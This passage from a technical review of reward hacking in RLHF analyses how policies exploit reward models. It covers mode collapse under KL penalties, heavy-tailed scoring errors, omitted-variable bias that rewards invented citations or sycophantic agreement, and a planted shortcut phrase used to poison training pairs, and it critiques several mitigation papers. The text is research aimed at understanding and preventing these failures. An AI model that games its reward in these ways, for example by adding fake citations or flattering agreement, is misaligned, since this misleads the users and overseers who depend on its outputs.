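so of two equally good responses, the more probable one gets the larger push. Suppose two good responses that score 1 start at 20% and 10%, and a bad one that scores 0 starts at 70%. By the time the bad response has fallen to 1%, the first good response is about 14 times as likely as the second, although it started only twice as likely. With further training, the second one's share approaches zero.

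If the first response is overconfident and the second admits uncertainty, training nearly eliminates the second, even though the two are equally good and the score does not depend on candour. This happens because the overconfident response was more likely under the reference policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

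### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail if the reward model occasionally gives an enormous score by mistake. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They prove that if the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then some policies have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, these policies have no more true utility than the reference policy in the limit.

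For example, if the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t³, scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 points on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Scores above one million are rarer, but a policy needs to produce them only once in 100,000 responses to gain the same 15 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. This would not work with a normal distribution, because extreme scores are so rare that making them common requires a very large KL divergence.

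These policies change probabilities according to the score alone, so responses with equal scores keep the same probabilities relative to each other. That helps little here, because an extreme score is nearly always due to error and gives almost no information about true utility. The formula for the optimal policy also fails because the average of e^(r/β) is infinite, so there is no best policy for training to approach.

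The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to be light-tailed. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, although its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

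Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility and the error are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility rises without limit as β approaches zero. They consider independence unlikely in practice, and without it light tails don't guarantee a good result. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true utility, but individual errors are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for high scores then mostly selects mediocre responses with large positive errors, and true utility levels off.

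### Training that stops short of the optimum

Real training only approximates the optimal policy. Liu, Shi and Sun describe proximal policy optimisation, long the dominant algorithm in RLHF, as an approximate way to solve the penalised objective through a series of small updates. By the equation that proved π* optimal, the amount by which any policy falls short of the best possible objective is

β · KL(π ‖ π*).

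*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives the same relation. When β is small, a policy can be far from the optimum and lose almost nothing. Suppose an ignored feature occurs in 1% of the optimal policy's responses, and another policy produces only those responses, in the same relative proportions. Its KL divergence from the optimum is log 100, or about 4.6, so at β = 0.001 the shortfall is less than 0.005 points, which would be easy to miss in noisy training.

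A policy can also lose variety with little penalty, for the same reason. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that the standard KL penalty does not punish a policy for abandoning valid responses, so the policy can settle on a few shortcuts. The penalty does rise, because the lost probability moves to other responses, but the increase is small. If a policy drops responses that hold half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its KL divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69.

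A language model also can't adjust each response separately, because the same weights produce all of them. An update that makes one kind of response more likely can change the probability of others that have the same score or that never appeared in training. The Price equation still accounts for these changes after the fact, because ω measures what the update did. But ω then no longer depends only on the score, and the reference policy's correlations may not predict which ignored features will change.

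### Directions of the weight updates

One recent study found that training moves in less stable directions when a model hacks its reward, but these are directions of the policy's weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier reported that the strongest single direction of each weight update recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning and grows roughly linearly during training, which suggests that such updates have a simple structure.

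In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a clean run with one in which a three-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a loophole in mathematics prompts. At steps 20 and 80, they found the strongest output direction of each weight matrix's total change since the start of training. In the clean run, the average similarity between the two directions was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers fell below 0.1.

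They then tried to prevent hacking with trusted-direction projection. The method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. All runs used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole:

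| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The projection preserved true performance without lowering its peak, so it did not simply stop the model from learning. The clean examples may explain part of the benefit. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary.

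The result doesn't show that hacking follows directions the reward ignores, because exploiting the loophole raised the reward. Deng and colleagues also measured changes in the policy's weights, whereas the ignored directions are in the reward model's hidden state. The weights could keep moving in the same direction while candour steadily declined, or change direction sharply while every ignored feature stayed the same.

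## Whether observed reward hacking follows ignored or misweighted directions

If two responses differ only along ignored directions, they get the same score. For the worse response to score higher, the two must also differ along a direction that affects the score.

Suppose people value 2a + c, where a is accuracy and c is candour, and a reward model's score is r = 2a, which weights accuracy correctly but ignores candour. Two equally accurate responses get the same score, even if one is evasive. If the evasive response is 0.1 units more accurate and 3 units less candid, it scores 0.2 points higher, although its true value is 2.8 lower. It wins because it is more accurate, but the ranking is wrong because the score ignores candour. We therefore can't tell from a single wrong ranking which direction caused the error.

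Closely matched pairs are more informative. If two responses are alike except for one flaw, a reward model that ignores the flaw gives them nearly equal scores. Small accidental differences then decide the order, so the model should rank about half of such pairs correctly. If it ranks far fewer than half correctly, it must be misweighting the flaw by raising the score for it instead of lowering it.

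Researchers are probably more likely to notice misweighted directions than ignored ones, because training increases a wrongly rewarded feature until someone sees it. An ignored feature may only decline gradually, as in the earlier Gaussian example, while the training curves look normal.

### How a missing feature becomes a wrong weight

Ignoring one feature can also cause a wrong weight on another. Suppose the true value is αx + γz, but the reward model has no access to z. If one fits numerical ratings by least squares using x alone, the weight on x becomes

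α + γ · Cov(x, z) / Var(x).

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. Training on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss gives roughly the same weight, but shrunk towards zero, because the missing feature also acts like noise in people's choices.

In legal answers, for example, x could be the number of citations and z how well the law supports the answer. Suppose people care only about support, with α = 0 and γ = 3. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the weight on citations is 1.5. This weight gives the best available prediction on the training data, where citations tend to accompany sound answers. But a policy that adds two invented citations gains 3 points without improving the answer.

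The bias can also reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose people like appropriate caveats (α = 1) and like correct answers much more (γ = 4), but caveats are more common in incorrect answers, with a correlation of −0.5. A reward model that can't judge correctness then gives caveats a weight of 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.

In both examples, the weight on x is wrong because the model omits z. If the model included z, the weight on x would return to its true value. Deleting x would stop the policy from exploiting it, but would also remove the score's only information about z.

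Changing the head can fix the error if the final hidden state contains z and the head fails to use it, but not if the earlier layers never computed z or discarded it.

### Editing failures out of the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs of responses, and tests whether editing the reward head fixes the failures the benchmark exposed. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers for 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to contain one flaw, such as an invented case or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs come from an existing set of general prompts, and the worse response in these pairs may answer a different question or contain errors that polished writing makes harder to notice.

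Eight open reward models ranked between 67.5% and 84.1% of the test pairs correctly, with ties counted as failures. Across the 104 combinations of model and category (13 categories per model), accuracy was below 50% in ten, but more than two standard errors below in only two. In those two, GRM-Llama-3.2 ranked 21% of 70 pairs correctly when the flawed answer had lost its caveats, and the smallest Skywork model ranked 34% of 62 pairs correctly when the flawed answer had invented sources. These results suggest that the models give the relevant directions weights with the wrong sign. A model that ignores the flaw would score near 50%, but a mixture of pairs with errors in both directions could also produce that rate.

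To edit a model's head, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four legal categories that the model ranked worst, with 18 to 20 training pairs in each. They kept only the "fooled" pairs, in which the flawed answer scored higher, and averaged the change in the final hidden state from the good answer to the flawed one. This gives one hacking direction per category. If P is the projection onto the subspace these directions span, the edited head is

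w′ = w − αPw,

where α is now the strength of the edit. BiasReducer, described earlier, edits the head in a similar way but starts from named attributes instead of the model's own failures.

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted categories, but the gains they report for the eight individual models average 24.0. They also state that every model improved on the remaining categories, but in their results three models fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples produced much smaller gains on the targeted categories, but this comparison is fairly weak because the fine-tuning used only 157 benchmark pairs, mixed with several hundred general ones, and left the head frozen.

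As with BiasReducer, the edit leaves the hidden states unchanged, so the failures it fixed came from the weights and not from missing information. GPT-5-mini wrote all the flawed legal answers, so the edit may partly detect that model's rewriting style. But this is unlikely to fully explain why accuracy also rose by 1.1 to 20.7 points for seven of the eight models on RM-Bench-Hard, which has different pairs.

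### What the hacking directions show

Liu and colleagues found that the cosine between the head w and the average change from good to flawed answers was −0.05 when they used all training pairs and +0.24 when they used only fooled pairs. They conclude that the fooled pairs better isolate what the model wrongly rewards. But a fooled pair is defined as one where moving from the good answer to the flawed one raises w · h, so the second cosine has to be positive.

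The figure for all pairs doesn't have this problem, but it averages over large differences. Across 31 combinations of model and targeted category, the cosine ranged from −0.54 to +0.54 and was positive in 14. GRM clearly misweighted the direction for missing caveats, where the cosine was +0.33 and the model preferred the flawed answer in all 20 training pairs. In the 17 combinations with a negative cosine, the head penalised the flaw on average, even though these were among each model's worst categories. The errors in these combinations came from individual pairs in which other differences outweighed the penalty.

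Liu and colleagues selected edit strengths from 1.10 to 2.50. A strength of 1 removes the head's component in the hacking subspace, and anything higher reverses it, so the edited models penalise the hacking direction rather than ignore it. If the original head gives 0.4 points per unit of movement along Pw, a strength of 1.25 changes this to −0.1 and a strength of 2.5 to −0.6.

Reversal may be right if the direction indicates a worse answer, but the way Liu and colleagues chose the strength also favours it. In the benchmark, moving from the good answer to the flawed one is always bad, so a larger penalty usually helps until it reduces accuracy elsewhere. In ordinary use, a sound answer with several real citations might lie in the same direction as one with invented citations, and the edited model would penalise both. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited models, so it isn't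 known whether a policy would learn to avoid citations or find some other way to exploit the new weights.

### Whether hacking directions interact

Liu and colleagues argue that reward hacking arises from directions that interact. They split each hacking direction into a part that reflects general style and a remainder, and removed each part separately from the head. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average, and removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 points. Removing the original hacking direction raised it by 16.7 points, much more than the 4.5-point sum of the separate effects.

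A linear head leaves no room for this kind of interaction. Write the hacking direction as v = s·u₁ + c·u₂, where u₁ is the style direction, u₂ is the direction of the remainder, and the two are at right angles. If a flawed answer differs from a good one by one unit along v, its lead is

w · v = s(w · u₁) + c(w · u₂).

Removing u₁ from the head eliminates the first term, removing u₂ eliminates the second, and removing v eliminates both. The changes in the score gap from removing u₁ and u₂ separately therefore add up exactly to the change from removing v.

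The effects of the two removals on accuracy need not add up, even if style and the remainder don't interact in the model, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose style and the remainder each give the flawed answer 0.5 points, while other differences give the good answer 0.2. The flawed answer leads by 0.8. Removing either one leaves it ahead by 0.3, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing both puts the good answer ahead by 0.2, which corrects the ranking.

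The arithmetic is more complicated for pairs that also differ in other ways along u₁ and u₂, because removing v removes only one direction from the plane that u₁ and u₂ span. But each edited score is still a weighted sum of the entries of h, so a discrepancy for these pairs comes from the geometry of the edits.

The experiment also doesn't measure how many directions reward hacking involves. The subspace has three or four dimensions because the researchers estimated one direction for each of three or four categories. The edited head is still a single direction, however many dimensions the subspace has.

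### Biases that a linear edit can remove

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, estimated directions from named biases instead of failures. For length, the direction was the average difference in hidden states between verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, then removes the component along this direction from every hidden state. With a linear head, this is equivalent to removing the direction from w, as HARVE's edit does at a strength of 1.

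They tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones on school mathematics questions. The table gives the share of questions on which three of these models ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before and after | Verbose correct answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
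| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |

DeBERTa rewarded length, while the newer models penalised it. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. For these models, the edit removed most of the penalty without affecting accuracy on concise answers. Once the edit removed the effect of length in DeBERTa, the model could no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so it had largely ignored correctness as well as misweighting length.

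The results for uncertainty were more encouraging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models ranked it above an incorrect one 22.6 points less often on average. After the edit, the average penalty for each model was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The edited models still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they got right, and mostly preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong. The hidden states already contained this more useful distinction, but a general penalty on hedging had obscured it.

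A related test raises some concern about HARVE's reversed weights. Fein and colleagues added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well each model's preferred confidence level matched its actual correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when they removed the confidence directions at a strength of 1, but fell to 0.01 at 1.5. For two Llama-based models, a strength of 0.5 worked best and a strength of 1 was worse than no edit. The confidence directions evidently contained useful information that too strong an edit destroyed.

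Removing a bias from a reward model's scores also does not necessarily improve the responses it selects. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to held-out mathematics questions. The length edit raised the accuracy of DeBERTa's choices from 32.8% to 36.4%, but changed the newer models' results by at most 0.2 points. The newer models' scores had hardly depended on length among these candidates before the edit.

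### Why sycophancy resists a linear edit

Agreement with the user is harder to correct because it is sometimes right. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and tried to remove the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. Harmful agreement in the table means accepting a wrong suggestion on a question the reward model otherwise got right. Helpful agreement means accepting a correct suggestion on a question it otherwise got wrong. The results are for BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks:

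| Reward model | Harmful agreement, before and after | Helpful agreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Helpful agreement fell more than harmful agreement in every model. On the mathematics questions, the edit raised AllenAI's harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7%.

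Omitted-variable bias offers a simple explanation. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and let t be 1 if the user is right and −1 if not. The true value is the product gt. If users are right 70% of the time and the score can't depend on t, the best weight on g is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the score rewards agreement whether or not the user is right. Setting the weight to zero stops the score from rewarding agreement when the user is wrong, but also when the user is right, because the score still doesn't depend on t.

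A further test suggests that the final hidden state lacks much of the information needed to distinguish helpful from harmful agreement, at least in a form a linear head could use. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. In four of the five models, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. For separating uncertain from direct answers, it was between 0.81 and 1.00, and removing one direction brought it close to chance. Sycophancy therefore seems to result at least partly from ignoring the distinction between helpful and harmful agreement, which leads to too much weight on agreement.

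Fein and colleagues also list sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models among the biases that resist a linear edit, but their evidence for this is weaker. Removing one direction reduced the classifier's AUC for style to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much as it did for uncertainty. The bias was small on average, with rank correlations of about 0.1 between a response's score and how typical the response was of a given language model, although individual correlations reached 0.37.

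### Discarding dimensions

Some researchers try to prevent reward hacking by giving the reward head less information. InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compresses each response into a random code S and trains the model to maximise

I(S; label) − β · I(input; S | label).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favors a code that predicts preferences, and the second penalizes any other details of the input that the code keeps. β sets the strength of that penalty.

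Compression should help with undetermined directions. A feature that hardly varies between paired responses does little to predict the labels, so dropping it shortens the code more than keeping it with an arbitrary weight. But if annotators chose longer responses, or if length stands in for a missing feature, length does predict the labels, and compression favors keeping it whether it is a good reason for the preference or only a reliable shortcut.

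In the InfoRM experiments, GPT-4 compared the responses of policies trained with different reward models. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy based on Mistral-7B won 75.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on a standard reward model and lost 8.6%, but the standard policy had no KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, where the standard policy had one, the InfoRM policy lost more often than it won with two of the four language models.

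The researchers also found that responses GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay unusually far from the starting policy's responses in the space of codes. They added a penalty on this distance during training, which generally improved the win rates further. But the distance depends only on what the code retains, so the penalty can't detect a change that affects only features the code discards.

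CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), splits the hidden state into two codes and gives the reward head only the first. A second head learns to predict preferences from the other code, while training adjusts the network to make those predictions fail. The network must also reconstruct the hidden state from both codes, so it can't meet these objectives by discarding everything.

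They compared several reward models on mathematics, using preference pairs and the accuracy of policies trained on each model:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Policy accuracy, GSM8K and MATH | Policy accuracy, five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

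InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the standard model, yet the policy trained with it ended up far worse than it started, and predicted reward diverged from true accuracy. Compression could explain this if it discarded a feature that correct solutions need, because the policy could then lose that feature without losing reward. But a wrong weight on a retained feature could have the same effect, and Yang and colleagues did not test which explanation was right. Their result at least shows that discarding dimensions can be dangerous, and that accuracy on preference pairs may give little warning.

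CausalRM did better in a test with a planted shortcut. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of training conversations. If they added it independently to each response, then among pairs where only one response had the phrase, it was the chosen one 16 times out of 17. The best Bradley-Terry weight on the phrase is therefore log 16, or about 2.8. On test pairs where the phrase was equally common in both responses, the standard model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data. The drop was 4.0 points for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

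It isn't obvious why CausalRM resisted the shortcut so well. The phrase predicts the training labels, and the method pushes predictive information out of the second code, so its objective seems to favour keeping the phrase in the first code. The experiment is evidence that the method works, but not that it works by separating causes of preference from correlates.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsity instead of a narrow code. The score is a sum of non-negative factors with non-negative weights, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The paper reports less reward hacking than with standard models. Like compression, though, sparsity tends to remove weak factors whether or not they matter to people, and it can leave a strong shortcut in place.

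### Adding dimensions

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps several scores separate for longer. It uses a preference model that represents each response by k pairs of numbers, with each pair serving as one dimension. The model compares two responses separately on each dimension and adds the results with weights that depend on the prompt. During training, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the method compares each response with the others on all k dimensions. It then rescales the results so that every dimension has the same spread before adding them up.

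The rescaling matters when one dimension varies much more than the rest. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 for verbosity and 1 each for factual accuracy and safety, with equal weights. A response that is one standard deviation higher on verbosity and one lower on each of the others scores 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 without rescaling, so training would encourage it. With rescaling, it scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and training would discourage it. If one dimension's share of the variance grows during training, a controller also lowers that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

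The policy trained with one dimension reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.2% on AlpacaEval 2. With three dimensions it reached 56.5%, and with six it did slightly worse than with three. A policy trained on an ordinary scalar reward model with the same preference data reached 41.9%. Rescaling all the dimensions together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points and increased the average response length from 1,600 to 2,104, which suggests that the method works partly by limiting an overweighted preference for length.

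Umer and colleagues prove that their method rejects a policy that improves one dimension at the expense of the rest if the policy's weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. They contrast this with a scalar reward, which would always favour such a policy if it scored higher. But their method also adds the dimensions into one number before updating the policy, and a scalar reward with suitable weights would reject the same policy, so the method's advantage lies in how it sets the weights.

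Extra dimensions can therefore help with misweighted directions, especially when a legitimate preference has too much influence. They help with an ignored feature only if the preference model learns to represent it. Umer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their method can amplify biases the model already has. Rescaling could also make undetermined directions worse. If eight responses are equally safe and their safety scores differ only by noise, the method stretches that noise to the same spread as real differences in accuracy. Three dimensions worked best, which Umer and colleagues attribute to the particular preference dataset. That number is not an estimate of how many directions a scalar reward model uses.

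### Combining several reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the accuracy of the medium-sized models averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

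Reward models trained on the same data, with nearly the same accuracy, could give very different scores to new responses, which is good evidence that the data left some directions undetermined. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, probably because they started from similar features and so ended up with similar weights on those directions. Accordingly, ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles that differed only in later training, and both did better than single models.

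In the earlier example about South Africa's president, weights of (2, 1, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 1) on accuracy, length and candour fitted the data equally well. If a policy adds three units of length and nothing else, reward models with these weights raise its score by 3, 9 and 0 points. The average gain is 4 points, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. One rule that Eisenstein and colleagues tested subtracts the standard deviation from the average, which reduces the gain to about 0.3 points.

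The same rule does not correct a mistake that all the models share. If each gave length a weight of 1, all three would add 3 points and there would be no disagreement to subtract. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such failures in policies trained with ensembles. The policies wrote summaries that were too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too long when it measured general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. There would also be no disagreement if every model gave candour no weight, since a loss of candour would leave every score unchanged.
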